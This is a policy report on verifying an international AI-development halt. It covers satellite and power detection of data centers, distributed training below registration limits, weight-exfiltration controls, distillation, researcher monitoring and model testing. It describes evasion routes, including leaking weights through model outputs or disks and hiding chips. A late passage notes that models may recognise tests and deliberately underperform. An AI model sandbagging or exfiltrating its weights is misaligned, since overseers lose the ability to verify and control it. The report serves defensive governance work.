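Satellite images work well for the largest data centers. Epoch AI has mapped 96 large AI data centers with a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. The one with the most computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. But according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group finds sites through news reports and its earlier research as well as satellite images, then works out their size from images, building permits and company documents. The map is therefore good evidence that analysts can measure a known data center, but weaker evidence that they could find one whose owner had kept it out of the news. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that the sites on an earlier version of the map held only 15% of the world's AI chips.

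They base their estimate of which unknown sites could be found on a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images. It identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They therefore put the limit of reliable detection at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that this rests on one study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The think tank IFP recommends that US agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without another state's cooperation.

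Data centers are harder to detect below 10 megawatts because their cooling equipment and buildings are less distinctive. Rows of tall cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, about 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters, so a row of large cooling towers beside it would be unusual. But 3% of the smaller buildings in a large country is still many buildings, and analysts would have to rule most of them out by the size and layout of their towers. A site with 1,000 H100s could use the kind of chillers found on hotel roofs. With 100 H100s, the whole installation would fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

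Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but their pictures still show only its exterior. They also need permission to fly over, which a state with something to hide can refuse.

A building's heat may reveal activity that its appearance doesn't. DataCentreNews UK reported that SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images, says its images can show whether a whole data center is running and which of its cooling systems and substations are working. Such images would help check a site that the host party claimed to have switched off, but would be less useful for finding a one-megawatt site in a city full of warm buildings.

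Electricity records have a similar limit. A data center uses power at a steady rate day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but the load doesn't prove the customer is running AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of at least that size worldwide, which probably misses many in China. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some far larger than 10 megawatts. Lowering the threshold to one megawatt raises the number of data centers to between 1,325 and 30,000, and at 100 kilowatts the search would have to include millions of ordinary businesses. A state can also withhold the records or generate power on site.

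Power records and satellite images work better together, because a building can look like a warehouse and still use electricity like a data center. The combined search would produce a list of suspected sites that inspectors would then have to visit. An inspector in the right room can recognize even a single rack of AI chips, but there could be too many sites to visit. The United States and Russia allowed 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear sites. At that rate, visiting every data center in the 10-megawatt estimate once would take between 19 and 74 years. Inspectors would need either to shorten the list considerably or to have the right to make far more visits.

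All these limits are for an owner who isn't trying to hide. If the owner is trying to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Vibration sensors might help confirm an underground site, but only if someone already suspected it and could place the sensors nearby.

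The draft agreement requires owners to register clusters far too small for anyone to find from outside. The smallest site that satellites reliably detect is more than 600 times the size of the largest cluster that an owner may leave unregistered.

### Clusters too small to register

Distributed training makes this gap more serious. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that clusters each below the draft's registration limit could together exceed existing and proposed limits on training. The hardware cost ranged from $1.6 million for the draft's training limit to $3.8 billion for California's threshold.

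The upper end of that range is less certain than the lower end. The largest published training run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half of the draft's limit, and Rahman's simulation extrapolates far beyond it. The simulation also assumes that the developer has plenty of good training data and is willing to spend up to two years training. At the $3.8 billion level, so much of the work would be wasted that the model would be only about as good as one trained normally with a fifth of the computing. But the result that matters most for the draft agreement is the one at its own limit, which is much lower and requires little extrapolation.

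Rahman compared six possible countermeasures. His ratings are judgments rather than measurements.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
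| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He recommends the first four. A registry is especially useful because scattered chips work less efficiently than chips in one place, so the developer needs more of them and has more to hide. Scattering also makes whistleblower programs more useful, because installing and maintaining equipment at hundreds of sites takes many people, any of whom might talk, whereas one secret building can have a small, trusted staff. An inspection of a single site could expose the others.

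The draft's definition of a cluster counts only how fast the chips can calculate, but the size of the model that a cluster can train also depends on its memory. Rahman's memory limit would close this gap by requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. He estimates that this would raise the cost of secretly training a model with 10^25 operations by about 50%, and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Ordinary research workstations would stay well below the limit. Collections of gaming chips would too, because they use a different kind of memory, so only the limit on calculating speed would cover them.

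Monitoring internet traffic comes last because nearly all of it is encrypted, and the small amount that scattered training needs is easy to disguise. Slowing everyone's internet connection would hurt private groups more, but no government could reasonably impose that on its whole population.

None of the six gets a high rating against a state. A private company would struggle to buy millions or billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without leaving records with banks and suppliers. A state can order its own chipmakers to supply the chips, pay from a secret budget and put them in buildings it already guards. It can instead rent computing abroad.

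## Keeping declared model weights off unlogged hardware

To do research on hidden chips, a covert project needs either experts to plan the experiments or an AI model that can do the experts' work. Recruited experts may reveal the project. Scher expects that automating restricted research would take both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model. An inspecting party that can't find all the chips can therefore still try to keep the weights off them.

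Running a copied model doesn't take many chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. That fits in the memory of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft agreement lets an owner leave unregistered. If 20,000 H100s were missing from the registry, they could run 1,250 copies at once without any log of the work.

### Why counting copies doesn't work

Inspectors keep track of uranium by bookkeeping. The IAEA takes the amount a facility held at the start of a period (B), adds what came in (I), subtracts what went out (O), and compares the result with the amount there at the end (E). It calls the difference "material unaccounted for":

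M = B + I − O − E

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of material, receives 20 and ships 15, it should have 105. If inspectors measure only 103, two kilograms are unaccounted for, possibly because of a measurement error rather than theft.

The same sum can't detect a stolen copy. If a data center has 40 registered copies of a model and someone secretly makes a 41st and takes it away, inspectors will still find 40, so M will still be zero. The thief needs to steal only one copy, and can then make as many more as the hidden chips can run. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that although the files are huge, copying them is trivial for anyone with unrestricted access.

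Files are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because a hash identifies a file exactly, while weighing and sampling uranium always leaves some error. This makes authorized transfers easy to check. A reader of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggested that when data moves between two monitored data centers, the hash recorded when it leaves the first should match the hash recorded when it enters the second.

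Accounting can thus show that the declared copies are where they should be, but to rule out an extra copy, inspectors have to control the ways out of the building. According to *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, the two ways are physically carrying the weights out and sending them over the internet connection. Leaks by radio or through power lines are probably too slow for a file this large.

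### Registering every version

A developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, while training it. Under one of the working draft's example rules, the developer would give an independent body a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash, to every checkpoint and to the training data. The developer couldn't later deny that a version had existed or substitute another one.

Another example rule would require approval before anyone used a model, even inside the company that made it. On declared chips, auditors could then re-run a sample of the work and check that it came from an approved version. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a prototype on the company's live systems already checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic has also begun signing all the text its models produce internally, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. But Anthropic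 is checking its own machines, and a rival government would need much stronger evidence.

Any change to a model changes its hash, so a company that adjusts a model weekly would have to register a new version each week. Inspectors would also need to know where each version runs. A pod of 200 H100s has enough memory for up to 16 copies of a one-terabyte model, so 1,000 such pods could hold up to 16,000 copies, not counting those on disks and in backups.

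Neither rule affects a copy on hidden chips. Scher compares approved-model lists to digital rights management, the locks that film and music companies put on their files, and notes that those locks have a poor record. But they have to work on devices the user controls, while an approved-model list would at least apply to hardware that inspectors monitor.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The size of the weights helps the defender. If a file has S bytes and the connection carries r bits per second, sending the file takes

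t = 8 × S / r

seconds, because each byte has eight bits. The table gives the results for one terabyte.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

These times assume the thief uses the whole connection and sends the file at full size. A copy stored at half the precision would take half as long, so whoever sets the limit should base it on the smallest copy that would still be useful.

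In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put preliminary limits of this kind on the systems that hold its weights. It hoped to tighten them eventually so that a thief who had broken into most of its systems would still struggle to get a model out before anyone noticed. Setting the limits also forced the company to learn what data was leaving its systems and why.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted a stricter version in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Security Level 5 is the highest level on a scale devised by the research organization RAND. It is meant to plausibly stop a state that assigns the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion to a theft. Only "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, would hold the most sensitive models. Hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave, even if a theft went undetected. Anything too large for the cap would have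 to travel on encrypted disks.

Companies may dislike these rules because they could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Under a halt, that would be an advantage, since the draft agreement is partly meant to prevent training across scattered sites.

A cap on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this condition, and a popular chatbot may not meet it. If the working draft's reference fleet answered each of its 17 billion daily requests with an average of one kilobyte, it would send out 17 terabytes a day. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave in 1.4 hours. Each of the fleet's 1,000 pods would send only 17 gigabytes a day, so the inspecting party would have to limit the total as well as the individual links.

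Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) suggests compressing the strong model's answers before they leave the secure area. A weaker model, which nobody minds losing, would run both inside and outside that area and predict what the strong model was going to write. The secure side would then send only the information needed to correct the prediction. The author thought this might compress answers a hundredfold, but was very uncertain. In the example, the fleet would then send 170 gigabytes a day, and removing the model would take up all of the fleet's output for about six days. The author gave the approach a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance of being a useful line of defense.

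Models used mainly for research inside a company should be easier to contain, because most of what they write can stay inside too. This is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. They suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and having less capable models carry it out elsewhere.

### Checking what the answers carry

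Someone who controls the machines could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Re-running the answers on trusted machines limits how much they can hide, because the hidden data makes the answers differ from what the model should have written. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) tested this on models of up to 30 billion parameters and estimated that it would lengthen the time needed to covertly remove a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days.

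If this check worked equally well behind a cap of one megabit per second, it would stretch the 93 days to about 50 years. But the channel can't be closed completely, because a model has to send its answers to someone. In the tests reported in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), some very slow leaks went undetected. Such leaks might be too slow to carry a whole model, but they could still carry small secrets.

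Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before anyone can react from those that take days or weeks and those that take months or years. They reason that the slowest may not matter, because the model may be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it. This holds while companies keep releasing better models. If an agreement halted progress, a stolen model could still be among the best five years later. Limits designed for today's competition would therefore be too loose for a halt.

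### Disks, pockets and exits

Network limits don't stop someone from carrying model weights out of the building on a disk. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so searching people is difficult. Redwood Research proposes a building with a single entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves. Staff would work in groups of five and watch each other. Maintenance might require few visits, so the searches wouldn't necessarily cost much.

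Thiergart and colleagues would also ban wireless devices from the secure areas, make people pass through double doors one at a time, and require two people to approve critical operations on the weights. Relatively few employees would have to follow the strictest rules. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study that introduced the security levels, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the full weights of the best model.

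The encrypted disks are harder to control because they are meant to leave the site. Inspectors could have each disk's contents hashed before it leaves, compare the hash with the register, and check the disk again when it arrives. They would also need to account for broken disks. Destroying these on site is simpler than proving they are empty, and disks cost little compared with AI chips.

Few of these measures are ready. Thiergart and colleagues' task force wants companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments soon, but it had concentrated on lost productivity rather than on the corresponding physical security. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, concludes that proven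 technology is enough to build these data centers today. They would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted access, so RAND recommends them for uses such as national security rather than for everyone.

### Proving that a machine is empty

Chips sometimes have to leave a logged building, for repair or sale. An agreement might also require a company to delete a model. In both cases the inspecting party would want proof that the weights are gone.

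The working draft adapts its memory tests to check that unlogged hardware isn't holding declared model weights. Inspectors load random data into a machine and then ask it questions about that data. A machine that has kept the weights doesn't have room for all the data, so it can't answer every question.

The chance of exposing the gap follows the same formula as random audits of the log. In a pod with 16 terabytes of chip memory, a hidden one-terabyte model would displace one-sixteenth of the random data, and 47 questions would have a 95% chance of exposing it. Filling the pod's memory takes tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state disks as well takes hours.

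The test works only if inspectors know how much the machine can actually store. It also fails if the machine can quickly fetch the missing data from a neighboring machine, so inspectors may have to disconnect it from the network first. The working draft leaves open how much data could survive in storage that the test can't overwrite.

Even a perfect erasure test covers only the machines that inspectors examine. If a company erases 40 copies of the weights in front of inspectors and keeps a 41st elsewhere, it will still pass all 40 tests. Proof of erasure is therefore most useful for equipment leaving a site whose exits inspectors already control.

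### When the owner is making the copies

Companies designed most of these protections to stop thieves. Under an agreement, the host government may order the company to hand over its weights, and the company may cooperate. The table gives a rough judgment of how well each measure would work in that case.

| Measure | Against an outside thief | Against the host party |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights | Strong while the keys are safe | None, because the host has the keys |
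| Vetting staff | Useful | None, because the host can choose people who will keep the secret |
| Capping outgoing data | Strong for large models | Strong only if inspectors can trust the equipment |
| Searching people and disks | Useful | Useful only if inspectors take part |
| Testing that memory is empty | Useful for discarded equipment | Useful only if inspectors know every device on the site |

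Even excellent security run by the host party can be weak evidence of compliance. Inspectors would need their own people at the exits and their own way to measure outgoing data, protected from the tampering that threatens other monitors. Network taps would help. If each hash in a tap's list covers the same amount of data, inspectors could count the hashes to see how much data crossed the link, and could spot an unexplained terabyte without reading any of it.

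Nothing can recover copies of model weights made before an agreement. Making a copy takes a few hours and an inexpensive disk, and breaks no rule at the time. Some old copies may be scattered even if no one meant to hide them. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

This is a serious weakness under a halt, when the strongest models may all be older than the agreement. The inspecting party should assume that a host government planning to cheat already has its own companies' best models. The inspecting party can still hope to keep those models from everyone else. A covert Chinese project would want American weights, and a covert American project might want Chinese ones, so each government has a selfish reason to guard its companies' models. Scher doubts that corporate security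 could keep out a well-resourced state, and governments may have to help.

### Distillation

A developer can also approximate a strong model without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training a weaker model on them. Most limits on outgoing data don't prevent this, because the answers are supposed to leave the hardware.

Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges in the campaigns against Claude. If they averaged four kilobytes of text each, they came to 64 gigabytes, about 6% of the size of a one-terabyte model. Even at one megabit per second, that much text would get out in about six days.

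Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had all accused China of training models on their outputs, a practice known as distillation. Lohn thought it unclear whether US laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit this. It is also unclear how much distillation has helped. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

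Unlike copying, distillation requires a covert project to train the imitation. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about ten weeks to perform 10^23 operations, the most that the draft agreement allows for further training of an older model. The project also has to collect answers from the model it is imitating. If that model is declared, the requests pass through logged hardware, where inspectors could look for the kind of pattern across accounts that exposed the campaigns against Claude.

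### What a few months are worth

A covert project could download a model. Once a developer has published its weights, nobody can recall them, and registration and exit controls are irrelevant. The best downloadable models are close to the best closed ones. In April 2026 Lohn estimated that Chinese models were about half a year behind the leading American ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, trails them by about six months.

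The gap may be wider for the skills that matter most. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. None of these estimates measures the gap to models that companies keep for themselves or directly measures the ability to do AI research.

By OpenAI's figures, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026. If a covert project had to use models seven months behind, its agents might finish only half as many of those tasks without help. The project could make up some of the difference by running more copies, but that would take more hidden chips, and it could improve the model only by doing more of the restricted research.

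A halt could preserve this gap, provided it also stopped developers from publishing stronger weights. A covert project without access to the best closed models would then have to start from the last downloadable ones, however long the halt lasted. If declared projects could keep advancing, as in Plan A, weight control would become more valuable each year, because the protected models would get further ahead of anything a cheater had copied before the deal.

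Controls on those new models could begin before training. Redwood Research suggests letting people and equipment move freely while a data center is under construction, then closing the exits before the first run. Inspectors could register every checkpoint from the start, so there would be no earlier period in which copies could have left unobserved. If a copy later turned up on undeclared chips, inspectors could identify the version from its hash and use the register to find which buildings had held that version and when.

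## Research by unlogged staff and on small offline machines

A covert project without a copy of a leading AI model can still rely on human researchers. They can think and talk without using a logged machine, and they can run many experiments on so few chips that the draft agreement would not require registering them.

### Which steps can leave the log

A researcher who thinks of a better way to update a model's weights can do the mathematics on paper, write the code on a laptop, try the method on a small model with a few AI chips, and read the results on the laptop. None of this passes through a network tap. But the small test doesn't show whether the method still works on a large model, and testing that may take thousands of chips.

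| Step | What it requires | What it might leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Forming ideas | A knowledgeable person or a capable AI model | Notes and conversations |
| Mathematics | Paper or a laptop | Notes |
| Writing code | A laptop | Files and earlier versions of the code |
| Small experiments | One to a few dozen AI chips | Purchase records and a shop-sized electricity bill |
| Reading results | A laptop | Charts and experiment records |
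| Tests at large scale | Hundreds or thousands of AI chips | A data center's power use and cooling, or a log entry if the chips are declared |

Written records are probably the best evidence of the early steps. Scher points out that research is difficult and researchers benefit from recording their ideas and results, so a search of their computers could find those records. But inspectors need a suspect before they can search anyone, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

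### How much computing a new idea takes

Eight H100s are enough for a lot of research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the best downloadable models of their time. All 36 concern pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it, and noted how fast the hardware was.

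About half of the innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s. Capping total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train its early model GPT-2 would also have ruled out only about half. A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute team behind the draft agreement interprets the same data to mean that about two-thirds would have fit within the draft's limit of 16 H100s.

The table gives some of Barnett's estimates and converts them to H100s. The last column assumes that 16 H100s perform 10^22 operations in a week.

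| Innovation | Hardware used, in H100-equivalents | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into pieces) | 0.02 | 9 × 10^18 | 9 minutes |
| Transformer | 0.09 | 4 × 10^19 | 42 minutes |
| RMSNorm (keeps the numbers inside a model in range) | 0.15 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2.4 hours |
| FlashAttention (speeds up part of the transformer) | 2.5 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 11 hours |
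| ZeRO (spreads training over many chips) | 50 | Negligible | Too few chips for the original test |

These figures leave out a lot of work, because the papers mostly describe experiments that succeeded and many don't include later tests on larger models. Still, the failures may not add much computation. Twenty failed experiments of 10^21 operations each would take 16 H100s about 15 days. A team short of chips could also run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

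Barnett found that the amount of hardware used to develop innovations roughly doubled each year, and calculated that the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if this continued. Research on that scale would be easier to detect. But researchers may have used more chips partly because they had more, so the trend doesn't show that a hidden team would need that many.

### Why small experiments can mislead

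Inventing a method can be cheap even if finding out how good it is takes a lot of computing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether innovations save the same proportion of computing at every scale. They describe the saving as a "compute-equivalent gain". If the old method uses C operations, the new one reaches the same performance with

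C / f(C)

operations, where f(C) is the gain. For some innovations f stays the same as C grows, so a small experiment gives the right answer. For others it rises, and a small experiment underestimates the benefit.

The researchers first removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements less than doubled training efficiency, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. This gain hardly changed across models of different sizes.

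The transformer's advantage, by contrast, grew with scale. The LSTM, the older design it replaced, needed about 8 times as much computing to reach a modest level of performance and about 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and estimated a 352-fold gain even for an early transformer. The sevenfold saving that the draft agreement cites for the transformer comes from an earlier study and doesn't vary with scale.

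The other large gain came from training models on more data relative to their size. Researchers had previously recommended too little data, partly because they based their advice on models that were too small. By 2023 the correction gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Together with the move to transformers, it accounted for 88% of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale.

The 352-fold estimate is uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. The study also leaves out data quality and everything after 2023. But Scher notes that people in the industry likewise report that many ideas work well in small experiments but poorly in large ones.

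Barnett concluded that limits on computing alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, whereas Gundlach and colleagues think such limits might slow it substantially. Much of this difference comes from what they measured. Barnett counted every innovation equally, but a few produced most of the progress. A hidden team that could make half the innovations might therefore achieve much less than half the progress.

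The transformer is a reason not to rely on this too much. Its inventors used a single machine with less than a tenth of an H100's computing power, and its advantage was already large in small models. A hidden team could have found it and known it was worth pursuing, though the same team would probably have got the balance between data and model size wrong.

DeepSeek-V3 shows both the value of better methods and the difficulty of using them without many chips. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for a Llama model that performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but even if it is right, training the model on 16 of the same chips would have taken 20 years.

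### Small-scale research after pretraining

Neither study covers post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model's behavior and skills. Post-training has generally taken much less computing than pretraining, so it may suit a small hidden team better. Agents can already do some of this research on very few chips. In *RSI-Master* (2026), agents running on the Chinese model Kimi-K3 had 12 hours to improve a small model on one Nvidia H100 chip, or a larger model on eight Nvidia H20s. The agents could also use other models over the internet. An offline team would have to run those models itself.

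The agents in *Athanor* (2026) did post-training research from start to finish for about $12,000 in chip time and model use. At $2 per chip per hour, that would pay for 16 chips for about 16 days. The agents' clearest limitation was that their ideas lacked variety, so a few good human researchers might still help such a project a lot.

### How many researchers matter

If a covert project needs experienced people, inspectors can watch those who have the necessary skills. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates how many such people there are, with the number depending on how widely inspectors want to look.

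| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Researchers critical to frontier AI | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The draft's designers reached the figure of 5,000 by nearly doubling the 2,708 people named in the contributor lists for six leading models, to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. The smallest estimate depends more on opinion. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large amount of computing to develop a frontier model. A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute team guesses that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current pace without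 the top 500 researchers, but calls this a gut estimate.

Secret recruitment is harder when a field has few experts. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that other governments might notice if a state hired top researchers for a secret program. If 30 well-known researchers stopped publishing and left their jobs in the same year, inspectors would have good reason to ask where they had gone. Inspectors would be less likely to notice a team of capable but unknown people. The draft's designers acknowledge that an attempt to build AI on completely different principles might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

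Automation weakens any check that depends on watching people. A covert project that replaced its experts with AI could run with only a few technicians, none of whom would have to be an AI researcher.

Sixteen chips would still provide only a little automated research. At $2 per chip per hour, they cost $768 a day, about a third of what the median OpenAI researcher's agents use at list prices. List prices include a profit, so the chips could do more than a third of those agents' work, but the project would also need them for experiments. By contrast, Transformer, an AI newsletter, reports in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek has in total.

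A project with thousands of hidden chips would be in a much better position, but Plan A's forecasters disagree about how far it would get. *Additional research for Plan A* describes its estimates of covert projects as a best guess with substantial uncertainty.

### Interviews and employment checks

Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in related fields. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. An interviewer could ask what someone had worked on since their last interview, then compare the answer with colleagues' accounts and the company's records.

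The number of interview teams needed depends on how many people inspectors include. If everyone is interviewed twice a year and each team conducts two interviews a day for 200 days a year, inspectors would need 25 teams for the 5,000 technical staff at top companies and 350 for the 70,000 conference attendees.

The draft lets the researcher's home government oversee an interview to prevent misconduct. This protects the researcher, but someone working on a secret government project is unlikely to admit it in front of that government's official. A state may also refuse to let foreigners interview people in its classified programs. Barnett's 2026 paper notes that such a refusal is a problem even if the state has no secret AI program, because its rivals can't confirm that it has none.

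Lie detectors wouldn't solve this. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists haven't established that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose 20 of 5,000 researchers belong to a covert project, and a test catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. It would flag 16 members of the project and 498 innocent people. Scher would use even a weak signal to prompt further investigation, but a result like this couldn't justify punishing anyone.

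Inspectors could also track where researchers work. This might reveal that a group had left for jobs nobody could explain, but it would fail if they moved to a country that refused to cooperate. Governments can make such moves less attractive by offering researchers other work. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center paid Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful research so that they had less reason to sell their skills.

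Some researchers might welcome these checks. IFP reports that in July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

### Monitored workplaces and resident auditors

Scher suggests putting monitoring software on work devices at declared organizations that are likely to do restricted research. Many employers already use similar software to prevent leaks. Inspectors could see only what automated analysis flagged, as with code review. The main weakness is that employees can use another device.

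A stricter version would require people to work in secure rooms without their phones or personal laptops. Inspectors could also look at door records and network activity, as companies do when they suspect an employee has a second job. These measures would make it harder to do hidden research during working hours or take code home, but they couldn't stop someone from remembering an idea and working on it in the evening.

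Resident auditors can notice things software would miss. The draft would place American and Chinese auditors in selected organizations, including former AI research companies. If OpenAI switched to only building products from existing models, for example, auditors could see who worked on each product. If 12 senior researchers supposedly maintained a product that needed two, an auditor could ask what the others were doing. But auditors could not observe people who have left the company or a separate project elsewhere.

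A cheaper check would be to have at least five employees from different parts of an organization regularly sign a statement that the organization is doing no restricted research. Scher expects this to be ineffective against a highly competent cheater. It could still discourage a manager who wasn't sure they would all lie.

### Reviewing large training runs for new methods

A hidden team needs a large cluster to use its ideas at full scale. If it uses a declared one, inspectors can look there for the results of the secret research without having to find the team. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks.

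The review would enforce the draft agreement's list of approved methods for runs above 10^22 operations. The developer would first give the technical body all the code and data, along with an estimate of the operations needed. Reviewers could examine sensitive material under supervision at the developer's site, but could not take copies away. They could refuse a run solely because they didn't get enough access.

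The reviewers would compare the code with the list, which by default would include all the major known methods. Software could do most of this comparison by checking each part of the training program, such as the model's structure or the rule for updating its weights. Inspectors could permit some small changes in advance, and the developer would have to report any it made. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model's abilities seemed worrying.

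An unlisted method would be evidence of restricted research, but an honest developer might have invented it while working on something permitted. The log could help inspectors tell which happened, because an honest invention should have a history of failed versions and small tests, at least some of them on declared chips. If a method appeared fully developed with no such history, inspectors would have reason to suspect that someone had worked on it elsewhere.

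One of several gaps in this review is that it covers only runs of at least 10^22 operations. Gundlach and colleagues' 352-fold estimate is for a run only slightly larger, so a team could probably recognize another innovation as important as the transformer using runs below the threshold. The agreement could extend the list to all training on declared chips. But a run of 10^22 operations costs only about $5,600 at $2 per chip per hour, so inspectors would have to review a great many runs.

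Some improvements also don't involve a new method. The shift in the balance between data and model size could have passed a review of the code, because it changed only how large a model developers trained and how much data they used. Reviewers would therefore need to check a run's settings as well as its methods. The developer also has to submit its data, but reviewers may not be able to tell whether improvements in the data come from secret research.

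The review can't catch a method that a covert project uses only on hidden chips. But it keeps the project off the largest clusters, which makes the search for hidden chips more important.

### Testing the finished model

After a declared run, inspectors can test whether the model performs better than expected for the amount of computing reported. If a model trained with 10^23 operations performs as well as one that used to need 10^24, the developer may have used an undeclared method or more computing than it reported. Scher thinks this test would be especially useful where inspectors know little about how developers train their models.

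Small gains would be hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most older collections of web text differed in training efficiency by no more than a factor of three. An unexplained threefold gain could therefore come from a better choice of permitted data. Threefold is also the yearly improvement from algorithms projected in the draft agreement, so a test might not detect a year of secret progress. A tenfold gain would be much harder to explain without secret research.

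A model may also deliberately do badly on a test. Models are getting better at recognizing tests, and no current method can establish the most a model can do. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that the developer has made no secret progress. Inspectors also can't test a model they don't know about.

### The cost to privacy and civil liberties

Most people subject to these checks would have done nothing wrong, and many would come under suspicion for work that was legal when they did it. They might have to answer questions from a foreign government, explain a change of job, or let software read what they write at work. A government could also use these powers to track a political opponent who works as an AI researcher.

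Scher warns of political repression, excessive surveillance, leaks of sensitive information and the suppression of legitimate research. Even well-meaning officials could harm permitted research by applying the rules badly. Scher therefore favors automated checks, with people involved only when a check finds something suspicious. This would limit how much inspectors read, but employees would still know that software was reading everything.

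The restrictions would also limit speech. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would forbid parties to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The American law that makes nuclear weapons information secret by default also limits speech, and whether that is constitutional remains unsettled. The government dropped a 1979 court case that might have decided the question. The United States also used arms export rules to restrict encryption until 1996.

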